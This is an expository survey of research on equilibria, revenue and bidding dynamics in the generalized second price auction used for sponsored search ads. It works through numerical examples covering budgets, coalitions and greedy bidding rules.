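Lucier, Paes Leme and Tardos show in *On Revenue in the Generalized Second Price Auction* that the first part of this ranking changes when bidders are conservative. Among equilibria that rank advertisers by value, the one with the highest revenue is still envy-free. In any such equilibrium that is not envy-free, some bidder envies the slot above. The highest-placed of these bidders could raise its bid slightly, which would increase the search engine's revenue without giving anyone a reason to move.

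An equilibrium that doesn't rank advertisers by value can earn even more. In one of their examples, here with larger numbers, three slots draw 600, 400 and 100 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at $8, $7 and $6. Slot 3 is free because there is no fourth bidder. The best equilibrium in order of value earns $5,800. Putting the $7 advertiser first and the $8 advertiser second can earn about $5,833, because the $8 advertiser will pay up to $6 a click for slot 2 before dropping to the free slot, while the $7 advertiser will pay only $5.25. For three slots, the gain from a wrong order is always below 10%. There is no gain if each drop in clicks down the page is at least as large as the next one.

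### Revenue guarantees without envy-freeness

Nash equilibrium alone does not guarantee the search engine any revenue, because the loser of a one-slot auction can bid zero. But Lucier and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium among conservative bidders earns at least half of what VCG would collect from everyone except the top bidder. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011) prove the same bound in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* for equilibria that rank advertisers by value.

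The factor of one half comes from the price of moving up. When bidder s does not want to move up at the price it would really pay:

- bₛ₋₁xₛ₋₁ ≥ vₛ(xₛ₋₁ − xₛ) + bₛ₊₁xₛ.

This inequality links a bid to the bid two places below it, so applying it repeatedly down the slots gives only every second term of the VCG sum. The envy-free inequality gives every term because it links neighbouring bids. When advertisers are in order of value, the proof by Lucier and colleagues uses only moves of one slot up, so the bound also holds for locally stable bids in that order. For any other order, the proof first rearranges the bidders, which requires moves across several slots.

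The bound is weak when most of the VCG revenue comes from the top slot. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes construct such a case. In a version with round numbers, three advertisers each value a click at $10, and three slots draw 1,000, 101 and 100 clicks. One advertiser bids $10 and the other two bid 9.9 cents. The GSP collects $109, while VCG would collect $9,010, including $9,000 from the top bidder. The lower two bidders cannot profit from moving to slot 1, because they would have to pay $10 a click.

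The revenue guarantee is stronger if bidders avoid weakly dominated bids. A bid is weakly dominated if some other bid never does worse, whatever the rivals bid, and sometimes does better. Lucier and colleagues show that if each slot gets at most a fraction d of the clicks of the slot above, bidding less than 1 − d times one's value is weakly dominated. Without such bids, the GSP earns at least 1 − d times the VCG revenue. When the slots get 200 and 100 clicks, the guarantee is half the VCG revenue, and excluding weakly dominated bids raises the lowest equilibrium revenue from $400 to $500. When they get 200 and 199 clicks, the guarantee falls to 0.5% of the VCG revenue.

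The GSP can earn nothing even when bidders do not know each other's values. Lucier and colleagues describe three bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from $1 to $2, and three slots that draw, for example, 100, 50 and 50 clicks. In one equilibrium, one bidder bids its value and the others bid zero, so the GSP earns nothing, while VCG would earn $75 on average. A reserve price (a minimum bid) prevents this. For a family of value distributions that includes the uniform one, the GSP's expected revenue with a suitable reserve price is at least about a sixth of the highest that any auction could achieve.

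### Raising the price of the advertiser above

Revenue thus depends heavily on whether bids settle at envy-free points. Edelman and colleagues expect this because a bidder who envies the advertiser above can raise that advertiser's price without losing out if that advertiser then undercuts it. Suppose A bids $10, B $2.50 and C $2, and the two slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour. If B raises its bid to $2.90 and A then bids just under that, B gets slot 1 and earns $220 an hour instead of $200. At $3, B would still earn $200 after the swap, and above $3 it would earn less. B can therefore safely raise its bid to $3, the bottom of the envy-free range.

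Börgers and colleagues call this construction "ad hoc" and see no reason why bidders should worry about this particular response. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes point out that the response may not be in A's interest. If B bids $2.90, A earns $1,420 an hour in slot 1, and bidding just under B would cut this to $800. A gains from moving down only if B bids more than $6.

Edelman and colleagues also ask why B would want to raise A's price. B might leave it low as part of tacit collusion, in which advertisers keep each other's prices down without an explicit agreement. A could not return the favour on the same keyword, because C's bid sets B's price, but it could do so on another keyword where it ranks just below B. The researchers expect such arrangements to be rare, because they require precise knowledge of the market and careful execution. Automating them would require bidding software, which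 search engines must authorise and are unlikely to allow for collusion.

Dütting, Fischer and Parkes then consider a more demanding version of the argument, in which the advertiser above must prefer to move down and the bidder below must gain as a result. They show that the bidder below has a bid that meets both conditions exactly when it has the higher value. Take the equilibrium in which B bids $7, A $2.01 and C $2, so that B is in slot 1. If A raises its bid to $5, B loses $200 an hour and would rather have slot 2. If B then lowers its bid to just under $5, A gets slot 1 and earns $1,000 an hour instead of $800. Any bid by A between $3 and $6 meets both conditions.

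This version gives a strong reason to reject equilibria in the wrong order, but no reason to reject a low bid by B when A is already on top. In an example from Börgers and colleagues, bids of $11, $9 and $7 form an equilibrium in all six orders. This version eliminates five of them. The sixth ranks the advertisers by value but is still not envy-free.

### What weak dominance can select

Edelman and colleagues also present envy-freeness as an extension of the requirement, in an auction with one slot, that the loser bid at least its value. Börgers and colleagues reply that this requirement is convincing only because every bid other than the true value is weakly dominated with one slot. They therefore examine which bids are weakly dominated with several slots.

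If there are only two bidders and two slots, each bidder has only one undominated bid. Each is sure of getting at least slot 2 for free, so they compete only for the extra clicks in slot 1. Without C, A would bid $5 and B would bid $2, and A would pay $400 an hour, the same as under VCG.

With three or more bidders, a range of bids is undominated. When A, B and C compete for 200 and 100 clicks, B's undominated bids run from $2 to $4. If A bids $10 and C bids $2, all of these bids give a Nash equilibrium, but those below $3 are not envy-free. Avoiding dominated bids also rules out the envy-free bids between $4 and $6, which are above B's value. With 200 and 199 clicks instead, B's undominated bids start at two cents. In the example with six equilibrium orders, every bid is undominated in all six.

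### Bidding for an unexpected move up

Varian gives a reason for choosing a particular bid that does not involve harming anyone. A bidder's exact bid normally affects neither its slot nor its price, but it matters if the advertiser above unexpectedly bids less. Varian asks how high a bidder can bid and still be sure of earning at least as much as it does now if it moves up one slot. In the worst case, it just beats the advertiser above and pays almost its own bid. For B, which would go from 100 clicks to 200, the break-even bid is $3. If every bidder below the top bids this way, payments equal those under VCG.

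Varian also considers a defensive bid, the highest bid that would not make the advertiser above prefer to move down. For B, this is $6, the top of the envy-free range. He finds the break-even bid more compelling in practice. The defensive bid could also make B pay more than its value, although with 200 and 199 clicks that bid is only $2.04. Börgers and colleagues object that Varian gives no game-theoretic reason for focusing on envy-free equilibria.

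Milgrom and Mollner (2017), in *Equilibrium Selection in Auctions and High Stakes Games*, reach a similar conclusion from a general principle. In their "test-set equilibrium", players allow for one competitor playing a different best response from the one expected. If B bids $2.50, any higher bid gives A the same slot at the same price, so A might bid $2.75 instead of $10. If A does bid $2.75, B would earn $250 an hour by bidding $3 and $200 by bidding $2.50. If A bids above $3, B earns the same from either bid. B should therefore bid at least $3.

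The same test gives B no reason to lower its bid from $3.80 to $3. If A expects B to bid $3.80, A's best responses are all above $3.80, and B earns the same against them with either bid. Norman (2019), in *Evolutionary Stability in the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, reports that, in general, test-set equilibria in which each bidder settles on a single bid are envy-free in the GSP but need not produce VCG payments. This argument avoids the objection about retaliation because it does not require A to respond to B. It only requires A to be indifferent among its winning bids, which the GSP's payment rule ensures.

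### A rising clock

All these arguments assume that advertisers know each other's values. Edelman and colleagues introduce the generalized English auction to show how advertisers might reach a stable outcome without that knowledge. A clock shows a price that rises from zero, and each advertiser's bid is the price at which it chooses to drop out. The auction ends when only one advertiser remains, and the usual GSP rules determine slots and prices from the bids.

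Suppose i advertisers remain and the last one to leave did so at price bᵢ₊₁. An advertiser with value v then stays until the clock reaches:

- v − (xᵢ/xᵢ₋₁)(v − bᵢ₊₁).

At this price an advertiser is indifferent between taking slot i now and taking slot i − 1 at the price on the clock. With three advertisers and two slots, the first to leave gets no clicks, so each is willing to stay until the price reaches its value. C leaves at $2. If the slots get 200 and 100 clicks, B then leaves at $4 − ½ × $2, or $3, which ends the auction. A would have stayed until $6. The envy-free range for B's bid therefore runs from the price at which B leaves to the price at which A would have left. If the slots get 200 and 199 clicks, the range is $2.01 to $2.04.

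Edelman and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium in which each advertiser's leaving price varies continuously with its value. In it, each advertiser pays what it would pay under truthful VCG. The strategy remains optimal even if an advertiser learns the others' values, so it does not depend on guesses about rivals. The proof starts from the fact that leaving before the indifference price is never better than waiting for it. Staying past that price does not help the remaining advertiser with the lowest value, because the others will leave only at prices too high for it to want a better slot.

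The continuity condition is necessary for uniqueness. Suppose two bidders compete for a single object, and each normally leaves when the price reaches that bidder's value. But if their values are between $1 and $2, bidder 1 always leaves at $1 and bidder 2 always stays until $2. Edelman and colleagues show that this is also an equilibrium.

A rising clock may also be a poor model of how advertisers arrive at their bids, because a bid in the clock auction is final, while a search advertiser can lower its bid or return at any time. Edelman and colleagues compare the clock to other imaginary processes that economists use to approximate real markets, and acknowledge that it leaves out many features of these markets. Börgers and colleagues note that other models of the process are possible and don't choose among them. Some simple rules for revising bids lead to the same payments as the clock auction,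 but not every rule does.

### A ceiling on revenue

*Optimal Auction Design and Equilibrium Selection in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Edelman and Schwarz, 2010) gives another argument for the lowest envy-free payments. It starts from a repeated auction in which advertisers do not know each other's values, and calculates the most that a search engine could earn on average under any rules. The generalized English auction with the best reserve price reaches this maximum. If values are spread evenly between $0 and $10, for example, the best reserve price is $5, regardless of the number of bidders or slots.

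Economists use the model with known values to approximate where the repeated auction ends up. An equilibrium of that model is therefore a poor approximation if its average revenue is higher than the repeated auction could ever produce. When the search engine sets the best reserve price, the lowest envy-free payments already reach that limit, and all other envy-free equilibria exceed it.

The argument narrows the choice among envy-free equilibria but gives no reason to expect envy-freeness. A Nash equilibrium that earns less than VCG also stays under the ceiling, so the argument does not rule it out. The result also requires that values be drawn independently from the same distribution and that the reserve price be optimal. Edelman and Schwarz write that it "remains uncertain" whether the lowest envy-free equilibrium is the right one to select.

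### Spite and evolutionary stability

Norman proposes competition for survival as a reason why an advertiser would want a rival to pay more. A bidding strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone uses it, a single bidder who switches to another bid does no better than those who keep using it. In a small group, a bidder can do better than the others by earning more or by making them earn less, so stable bids can be spiteful.

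Norman proves that a Nash equilibrium with this property is envy-free if the same advertisers take part in every auction and the smallest step between possible bids is small. If each auction includes only some of the advertisers, an advertiser gains less by hurting other advertisers, and the proof no longer works. Norman leaves open whether stable bids are envy-free in that case.

Evolutionary stability also does not favour VCG payments. With one slot and two bidders who value a click at $2 and $1, the stable losing bid is $1.50, so the winner pays $0.50 more per click than under VCG.

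Such an equilibrium may not exist. Norman proves that one exists for one slot, and for two slots as the number of bidders becomes very large. Spiteful bidders raise their bids to one step below the bid above them, so A, B and C would all have to bid almost the same amount. If the top two slots get 200 and 100 clicks, B would envy A if that amount were below $4 and would lose money if it were above $4. So all three would bid about $4, including C, who values a click at $2.

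Even these bids are not stable. B makes almost no profit in either slot at $4 a click, so it loses almost nothing by matching A's bid. The tie gives B slot 1 half the time and cuts A's expected profit from $1,200 an hour to $900, so B does better relative to its rivals. The example therefore has no evolutionarily stable equilibrium. With very many bidders, the harm to A hardly changes the average profit of B's rivals, which is why Norman's existence result for two slots requires so many.

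### An occasional random bid

The case for VCG payments is also sensitive to a small change in who takes part. Hashimoto (2013), in *Equilibrium Selection, Inefficiency, and Instability in Internet Advertising Auctions*, adds a "noise bidder" who occasionally enters the auction with a random bid. This eliminates the equilibrium with VCG payments, even as the noise bidder's chance of entering approaches zero.

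In the running example, where the slots get 200 and 100 clicks, B bids $3 at VCG payments. If a random bid of $3.50 arrives, B loses its slot and earns nothing, when it could have kept slot 2 by bidding $4 and earned fifty cents a click. B therefore does best to bid its full value. A is still content with slot 1 at $4 a click, so the bids remain envy-free. If the slots get 200 and 199 clicks, however, A would prefer slot 2 when B bids $4. Hashimoto finds that the auction with a noise bidder may have no stable equilibrium. In his simulations, it had none for more than 95% of the parameter values when the page had five or more slots.

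## Budgets, position-dependent values and coalitions

The standard model assumes that advertisers can pay for every click they win, that each advertiser loses the same share of its clicks by moving to a lower slot, that a click is worth the same in every slot, and that each advertiser bids independently. Without the first three assumptions, the GSP may have no envy-free bids, and sometimes no Nash equilibrium. Without the fourth, the equilibria remain, but pairs of advertisers can often gain by changing their bids together.

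### Budgets

Díaz, Giotis and colleagues (2013), in *On the Stability of Generalized Second Price Auctions with Budgets*, compare four ways of running the auction when advertisers limit their total spending. Each advertiser submits a bid and declares a budget, and would rather have no slot than spend more than its true budget. Envy-freeness here counts only the slots an advertiser can afford.

| Rule | How the search engine fills the slots | Always a Nash equilibrium? |
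|---|---|---|
| Ignore budgets | By bid, as usual | No |
| Test the price | In order of bids, each advertiser gets the highest free slot it can afford at the next bid down | No |
| Test the bid | The same, but the advertiser must be able to afford the slot at its own bid | Yes |
| Best offer | From the top, each slot goes to the advertiser that can offer most for it, given its bid and budget, at the second-highest offer | Yes |

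If the search engine checks whether a bidder's budget covers the price, one bidder can push another out by lowering its own bid. Suppose one slot gets 100 clicks. One advertiser values a click at $10, has a budget of $500 and bids $5. Its rival values a click at $5, has a budget of $300 and bids $4. The first advertiser wins, pays $400 and earns $600. The rival cannot afford $400, so the bids are envy-free. But if the first advertiser lowers its bid to $3.50, the rival becomes the highest bidder and would have to pay $350, which it also cannot afford. The search engine then passes over the rival and gives the first advertiser the slot for free, because there is no lower bid.

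Here, a bidder can get a slot for less than its current holder pays by dropping one place in the list of bids, which is impossible in the ordinary GSP. The new bids of $3.50 and $4 are a Nash equilibrium because the rival cannot win the slot within its budget. They are not envy-free, because the rival would also like a free slot.

The same tactic can prevent any equilibrium from existing. In another of the paper's examples, given here with larger numbers, two slots draw 100 and 40 clicks. Three advertisers value a click at $50, $16 and $8 and have budgets of $5,000, $500 and $200. Suppose the $50 advertiser holds slot 1 and the $16 advertiser holds slot 2. If the $16 advertiser bids more than $5, the $50 advertiser can bid just below that and keep slot 1 for less, because the $16 advertiser cannot afford slot 1 at that price. If the $16 advertiser bids $5 or less, the $8 advertiser can afford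 to outbid it for slot 2. Díaz and colleagues find a profitable change in every other arrangement too.

An auction that ignores budgets can also have no equilibrium, although the example that Díaz and colleagues give does have one. Slot 1 gets 100 clicks and slot 2 gets one. The three advertisers value a click at $10, $9 and $14 and have budgets of $1,200, $1,000 and $800. Bids of $10, $9 and $9.50, respectively, are an equilibrium, but the printed proof omits the order in which they rank the advertisers. The $14 advertiser takes slot 2 and cannot afford slot 1, and the $9 advertiser would have to pay at least $9.50 for a click, which is more than its value.

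Smaller budgets of $800, $700 and $600 correct the example, provided ties go to the advertiser with the smaller budget. The advertiser in slot 1 must be able to pay for it, so the second-highest bid is at most $8. The losing advertiser values a click at $9 or more and can pay for the single click in slot 2, so it outbids the advertiser in that slot. If the top two bids are equal, the advertiser in slot 2 has the larger budget and gains by raising its bid to take slot 1. Each move is to a neighbouring slot, so conservative bidders have no locally stable bids either.

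The two rules that always have an equilibrium depend on advertisers being free to misstate their budgets. For example, when the search engine tests the bid, each winner in the equilibrium that Díaz and colleagues construct declares just enough to cover its own slot. If the search engine knows the true budgets, both rules can fail. Suppose three slots draw 100, 50 and 25 clicks, and four advertisers value a click at $10 and have budgets of $104, $103, $102 and $101, with ties going to the larger budget. In an equilibrium, each winner would have to bid at least as much as the next-poorest advertiser can afford for that slot, which is $1.03 for slot 1, $2.04 for slot 2 and $4.04 for slot 3. But the price is the next bid down, so the advertiser in slot 2 or slot 3 can always cut its bid and keep its slot for less, which then lets a poorer rival in.

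Even envy-free prices are guaranteed only if the budgets differ. If two advertisers value a click at $8 and $6, each has a budget of $200, and the slots draw 100 and 50 clicks, neither can afford slot 1 above $2 a click. At $2 or less, both prefer it to slot 2, even if slot 2 is free. If one budget is a cent larger, slot 1 can be priced so that only that advertiser can afford it, which removes the envy.

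When software bids to a budget or return target by scaling all of an advertiser's bids together, a different notion of equilibrium is needed. Dütting and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists for return targets. Hansen, Li and Nie (2026), in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*, prove that even approximating one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game.

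### Click rates that differ by advertiser and slot

Quality scores allow one ad to draw more clicks than another, but only by the same factor in every slot. If slot 1 draws twice as many clicks as slot 2 for one ad, it must do so for every ad. Cavallo and Wilkens (2018), in *GSP with General Independent Click-Through-Rates*, drop this requirement. They argue that it fits poorly now that pages mix text ads with images and other formats. They also argue that advertisers promoting a brand care about views as well as clicks.

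This version of the GSP sells the slots one at a time. For slot 1, the search engine multiplies each bid by the number of clicks the advertiser would get there. The advertiser with the highest product wins and pays the second-highest product. The search engine then sells slot 2 to the remaining bidders in the same way.

Suppose there are two slots and three bidders, and the assignment with the highest total value gives slot 1 to bidder 1 and slot 2 to bidder 2. Write x₃₁ for bidder 3's clicks in slot 1, x₃₂ for its clicks in slot 2, and so on. Cavallo and Wilkens prove that an envy-free equilibrium with this assignment exists exactly when:

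- (x₃₁ − x₃₂)v₃ ≤ (x₁₁ − x₁₂)v₁.

The extra clicks in slot 1 must be worth at least as much to its winner as to the losing bidder. If an ad's click rates are just a slot factor times an advertiser factor, this always holds. Their counterexample, with the click rates multiplied by 100, is:

| Bidder | Value per click | Clicks in slot 1 | Clicks in slot 2 | Value of the extra clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
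| 1 | $1 | 90 | 50 | $40 |
| 2 | $1 | 50 | 40 | $10 |
| 3 | $1 | 60 | 10 | $50 |

Bidder 3 must bid at least $1 a click, or it would envy bidder 2. If it bids $1, slot 2 costs $10 and slot 1 costs at least $60. Bidder 1 then earns at most $30 in slot 1 but would earn $40 in slot 2 at the current price. A higher bid from bidder 3 only widens the gap between the two prices.

In this example, the VCG prices of $60 for slot 1 and $20 for slot 2 are envy-free, but no bids in the GSP produce them. For slot 2 to cost $20, bidder 3 would have to bid $2 a click, which would raise the price of slot 1 to at least $120.

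The auction still has a Nash equilibrium in which bidder 1 bids $1, bidder 2 bids 25 cents and bidder 3 bids about 21 cents. The search engine then collects $14.58, compared with $80 under VCG. Cavallo and Wilkens prove that an auction with two slots always has an equilibrium that maximizes total value, provided that only one assignment of bidders to slots does so and ties go to the bidder whose clicks fall most steeply from slot 1 to slot 2.

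The existence of an equilibrium can depend on the tie rule. In another of their examples, bidders 1 and 2 value a click at $1 and get 100 clicks in either slot, while bidder 3 values a click at $2 and gets 40 clicks in slot 1 and 20 in slot 2. Bidders 1 and 2 win the slots. Whichever of them is in slot 1 pays at least twice as much as the other for the same number of clicks and would like to move down to slot 2. Only an exact tie for slot 1 between the other two bidders prevents this. If the bidder in slot 1 moved down, the tie would go to bidder 3, and the current winner of slot 2 would still be competing for that slot. With three slots, Cavallo and Wilkens show that no tie rule that ignores the bids can guarantee an equilibrium for all values.

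Equilibria can also waste more value than in the standard model. Suppose two bidders each value a click at $1. Bidder 1 gets 90 clicks in slot 1 and 10 in slot 2, and bidder 2 gets 100 and 90. The best assignment puts bidder 1 in slot 1 and is worth $180. But if bidder 1 bids nothing and bidder 2 bids $1, the reverse assignment is an equilibrium worth $110, and the search engine earns nothing. With two slots and conservative bidders, the loss can approach half of the best total.

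Cavallo and Wilkens restore the VCG outcome by letting bidders submit a separate bid for each slot and letting the search engine choose the order of sale. In the three-bidder example, the search engine sells slot 2 first. Bidder 1 offers $20 for it, which sets bidder 2's price. Bidder 3 then offers $60 for slot 1, which sets bidder 1's price. The search engine must also withhold any slot that attracts only one bid. Otherwise, a bidder could change its bids to get a slot for free.

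### Values that change with the slot

Börgers and colleagues let the value of a click depend on the slot, as their bid data suggest it does. They also let an advertiser benefit from being seen, even without a click. The most an advertiser would pay per click in slot s, written wₛ, is the value per click there plus the benefit of being seen divided by the slot's clicks.

They prove that an envy-free equilibrium exists if every advertiser satisfies two conditions for each slot s below the top:

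- xₛ₋₁wₛ₋₁ > xₛwₛ, so that the higher slot is worth more in total;
- wₛ₋₁ ≥ wₛ, so that the advertiser would pay at least as much per click for the higher slot.

Their result applies to Overture's ranking, which used only bids. All bidders then face the same price per click for a slot, so the proof allows click rates to differ in any way between advertisers. The proof uses prices at which one advertiser chooses each slot, and sets each advertiser's bid equal to the price of the slot above theirs. Prices cannot rise down the page when the search engine ranks by bid, and the second condition ensures that these prices meet that requirement.

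A benefit from being seen can easily violate the second condition. Suppose three advertisers value a click at $4 and being seen at $100 an hour in either slot. If the slots draw 200 and 100 clicks an hour, each advertiser would pay up to $4.50 a click in slot 1 and $5 in slot 2. Envy-free prices must equal these amounts, because the loser would envy a winner who paid less and a winner who paid more would lose money. But the GSP never charges more per click for slot 2 than for slot 1, so no bids are envy-free. Apart from a three-way tie at exactly $4.50, there is no Nash equilibrium either. If the second-highest bid is below $5, the loser would gain by taking slot 2, and if it is $5 or more, the winner of slot 1 loses money. Börgers and colleagues call the second condition "somewhat restrictive" and leave open whether a weaker one would suffice.

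When values vary by slot, one bid also has to represent several values. With two bidders and two slots, where slot 2 is free, each bidder's best bid is w₁ − (x₂/x₁)w₂. Suppose the slots draw x₁ = 200 and x₂ = 100 clicks. One advertiser would pay up to $10 a click in either slot (w₁ = w₂ = 10), and another would pay $9 in slot 1 but only $2 in slot 2 (w₁ = 9, w₂ = 2). The first should bid $5 and the second $8, so the second wins slot 1 even though the first values clicks more in both slots. This is the better assignment, worth $2,800 instead of $2,200. A single bid from each advertiser is enough to reach it because the auction only has to decide who gets slot 1.

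A third advertiser adds the risk of getting no slot. The $9 advertiser would pay up to $8 a click for slot 1 rather than take slot 2 for free, but only $2 a click for slot 2 rather than get nothing. If it bids $8 and the others bid $9 and $5, it gets slot 2 and pays $5 for each click, which is worth only $2 to it. If it bids $2 to avoid this, it may miss a profitable slot 1. Its undominated bids range from $2 to $9.

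### Bidders who act together

Even in a Nash equilibrium, two bidders may gain by changing their bids together. In *Stability Scores*, Feldman, Meir and Tennenholtz (2011) measure this risk by counting the groups that could change their bids in a way that benefits at least one member and harms none. The stability score lists the number of such groups of each size. In a Nash equilibrium, the number for groups of one is zero. They call one outcome more stable than another if it has fewer such groups at the smallest size where the counts differ.

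They use the score to compare truthful bids under VCG with the lowest envy-free bids under the GSP, which lead to the same payments. When advertisers A, B and C value a click at $10, $4 and $2 and the slots draw 200 and 100 clicks an hour, these GSP bids are $10, $3 and $2. The pairs can do the following:

| Pair | VCG | GSP |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B bids less, A saves | B bids less, A saves |
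| B and C | C bids less, B saves | C bids less, B saves |
| A and C | C bids less, A saves | no gain |

Under VCG, A's payment depends on C's bid, so A saves $100 an hour if C bids $1 instead of $2. Under the GSP, A would have to move down to slot 2 to benefit from a lower bid by C, and even if that slot were free, A would earn only $1,000 an hour, compared with $1,400 now.

With k slots, the k winners and the highest loser form k(k + 1)/2 pairs, all of which can deviate under VCG. Under the GSP, the k pairs of neighbours can always deviate. Whether another pair can deviate depends on how much the higher bidder loses by moving down to the slot just above its partner. If slot 2 drew 199 clicks, A would gain from moving there once C cut its bid to almost nothing, so all three pairs could deviate under both auctions. All three could also deviate at the highest envy-free GSP bids with 200 and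 100 clicks, because A is then indifferent between the slots and any cut by C makes slot 2 better.

Feldman and colleagues prove that the GSP does best when both click rates and values fall steeply at the top of the page and more gently below. If each gap between neighbouring values is also at least twice the next one down, only pairs of neighbours can deviate under the GSP. On a page with ten slots, 10 pairs can then deviate under the GSP and 55 under VCG. If click rates and values instead fall faster further down the page, and each gap between values is at least twice the one above it, all 55 pairs can deviate under the GSP too. The researchers cite evidence that actual click rates fall steeply at first and then more gently. The GSP's advantage over VCG is smaller for large groups, since a group can deviate whenever it contains a pair that can.

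The ranking depends on counting changes that leave one member no better off. In every pair in the table, the bidder who cuts its bid gains nothing. If every member had to gain, no group could deviate in either auction, and the two would tie. The score also gives a saving of one cent the same weight as a saving of $100. *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions* (2022), by Decarolis and colleagues, instead compares efficiency and revenue, and finds that the GSP does worse than VCG on both in simple settings where an agency coordinates its clients' bids.

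A joint change by the bidders can last. If B cuts its bid from $3 to $2.01, A saves $198 an hour. The new bids are still a Nash equilibrium, so neither A nor C has a reason to respond.

Feldman and colleagues propose a remedy for VCG in which the search engine sometimes sets a random reserve price and reveals it only after the bids are in. A winner who bids below its value to help another bidder then risks losing a profitable slot. If there are at least as many slots as bidders, no group can gain without harming a member. With fewer slots, the highest losing bidder has no slot to lose, so the search engine must also give losing bidders a small chance of a slot. The remedy does not carry over to the GSP, where bidders shade their bids even without a partner. B bids $3 for clicks worth $4, so it would lose a profitable slot if the reserve price were $3.50, and this risk gives it a reason to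 raise its bid.

### Missing and fragile equilibria

When advertisers have budgets, there may be no stable point, either because the search engine ignores the budgets or because of how it enforces them. The same can happen when an advertiser is willing to pay more per click for a lower slot. With general click rates and two slots, envy-free bids may not exist, but a Nash equilibrium still does, sometimes only because of an exact tie. With three slots and a fixed tie rule, there may be no equilibrium.

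Coalitions leave the original equilibrium in place but make it easy to disrupt, since one bidder can lower another's price at no cost to itself. Bid records would show bids continuing to change if there were no equilibrium, whereas a successful coalition could leave them steady at a lower price.

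## Bidders who follow simple adjustment rules

Even where stable bids exist, advertisers have to find them. An advertiser can look at the current bids, pick the most profitable slot and bid for it, then repeat this after its rivals change their bids. Cary, Das and colleagues (2007), in *Greedy Bidding Strategies for Keyword Auctions*, studied bidders who do this while assuming that all other bids will stay the same.

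Such a bidder can win its chosen slot with a range of bids. Cary and colleagues compare three rules for picking one:

- **Balanced bidding:** bid Varian's break-even amount, at which the chosen slot earns exactly as much as the slot above would at the price of one's own bid.
- **Altruistic bidding:** bid a cent more than the advertiser just below the chosen slot, which keeps the price low for the advertiser above.
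- **Competitor busting:** bid a cent less than the advertiser just above the chosen slot, but never more than one's value. This makes the advertiser above pay as much as possible.

Because there is no slot above slot 1, a balanced bidder who wants slot 1 bids halfway between its value and the current price, and a competitor buster bids its value.

### One round of each rule

Suppose advertisers A, B and C value a click at $10, $4 and $2, the slots draw 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and the current bids are $3.50, $2.50 and $2. A wants to keep slot 1. B would earn $100 an hour in slot 1, where it would have to pay A's $3.50, and earns $200 in slot 2, so it stays there. C cannot afford either slot and bids its value. If all three revise their bids at once, the new bids are:

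| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced bidding | $6.25 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Altruistic bidding | $2.51 | $2.01 | $2.00 |
| Competitor busting | $10.00 | $3.49 | $2.00 |

Under balanced bidding, A raises its bid to $6.50 in the next round, and nobody changes a bid after that. B's $3 is the lowest envy-free bid, so payments equal those under truthful VCG.

Competitor busting also settles in this example. With A at $10, B can raise its bid to its full value of $4, and all three then bid truthfully. Cary and colleagues point out that competitor busting can settle only at truthful bids, so those bids must be a Nash equilibrium. They are not an equilibrium if slot 2 draws 199 clicks instead of 100. A then prefers slot 2 and bids $3.99, just under B. B also prefers slot 2 and bids $3.98. They undercut each other a cent at a time until B's bid falls to about $2.04. A then returns to slot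 1 and bids $10, B goes back up to $4, and the undercutting starts again.

Altruistic bidding does not settle even when the two slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour. Once A bids only $2.51, B can earn $298 an hour in slot 1, so it bids $2.52. If they then take turns, they keep outbidding each other by a cent as they would in a first-price auction, a pattern the GSP's payment rule was supposed to end. An advertiser that always bids a cent more than the next-highest bid pays only a cent less than its own bid, so the GSP works almost like a first-price auction.

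### When balanced bids settle

Balanced bidding has a single resting point for any number of slots, provided that no two slots have the same click rate. Whether bidders reach it depends on the number of slots and on who revises when:

| Slots | Order of revisions | Do balanced bids always settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Two | All at once or one at a time | Yes |
| Three or more | All at once | No |
| Three or more | One at a time, in a fixed order | No |
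| Any number | One at a time, in random order | Yes, with probability 1 |

Cary and colleagues show how simultaneous revisions can keep bids from settling. Suppose three slots draw, for example, 300, 200 and 100 clicks. Four advertisers value a click at $161, $160, $159 and $100, and the last one always bids its value. When the other three bid about $130, the $161 advertiser would earn $9,300 in slot 1 and $6,100 in slot 3. The $160 and $159 advertisers also prefer slot 1, so all three raise their bids to about $145. Slot 1 would now earn the $161 advertiser only $4,725, so it aims for slot 3, where balanced bidding prescribes a bid of $130.50. The other two also aim for slot 3, and all three bids return to about $130.

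Taking turns does not prevent such cycles if the order is fixed. In another example, three slots draw 100, 10 and 9 clicks. The top three advertisers value a click at $102, $101 and $100, and a fourth bids $10. The top three revise their bids in order of value, and after six revisions every bid is back where it began.

These cycles end if bidders revise their bids in random order. Cary, Das and colleagues (2007), in *On Best-Response Bidding in GSP Auctions*, prove that from any set of bids, some finite sequence of revisions leads to the resting point, and a random order eventually produces such a sequence. They consider a random order realistic because search engines take an unpredictable amount of time to apply a new bid. Their upper limit on the expected number of revisions doubles with each extra slot, but bids settled much faster in their simulations. In a typical run with ten bidders,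 all the bids reached equilibrium after 329 revisions, about 33 per bidder.

Bidders can also avoid cycles by never aiming for a slot above their current one. In the example with the $161 advertiser, this stops the bidders in slots 2 and 3 from both aiming for slot 1 at once. Cary and colleagues prove that this restricted form of balanced bidding always settles at the same resting point, even when all bidders revise their bids simultaneously. Prices settle from the bottom slot up. The losing bidders first raise their bids to their values, which fixes the price of the last slot, and the winners then sort into order above them.

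In simulations with three slots and four bidders, a bidder earned about 10% less under the restricted rule than under the unrestricted one when each slot drew less than 60% as many clicks as the slot above it. When click rates were nearly equal, the bidder earned more under the restricted rule, probably because unrestricted bids often failed to settle.

(The published definitions of altruistic bidding and competitor busting contain the same restriction, apparently by mistake. With it, altruistic bids of $2.02, $2.01 and $2 by A, B and C would be a resting point, but Cary and colleagues state that altruistic bidding has none when click rates differ.)

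The choice of rule also affects revenue. In the simulations, competitor busting earned the search engine up to 20% more than VCG, while altruistic bidding earned much less than VCG.

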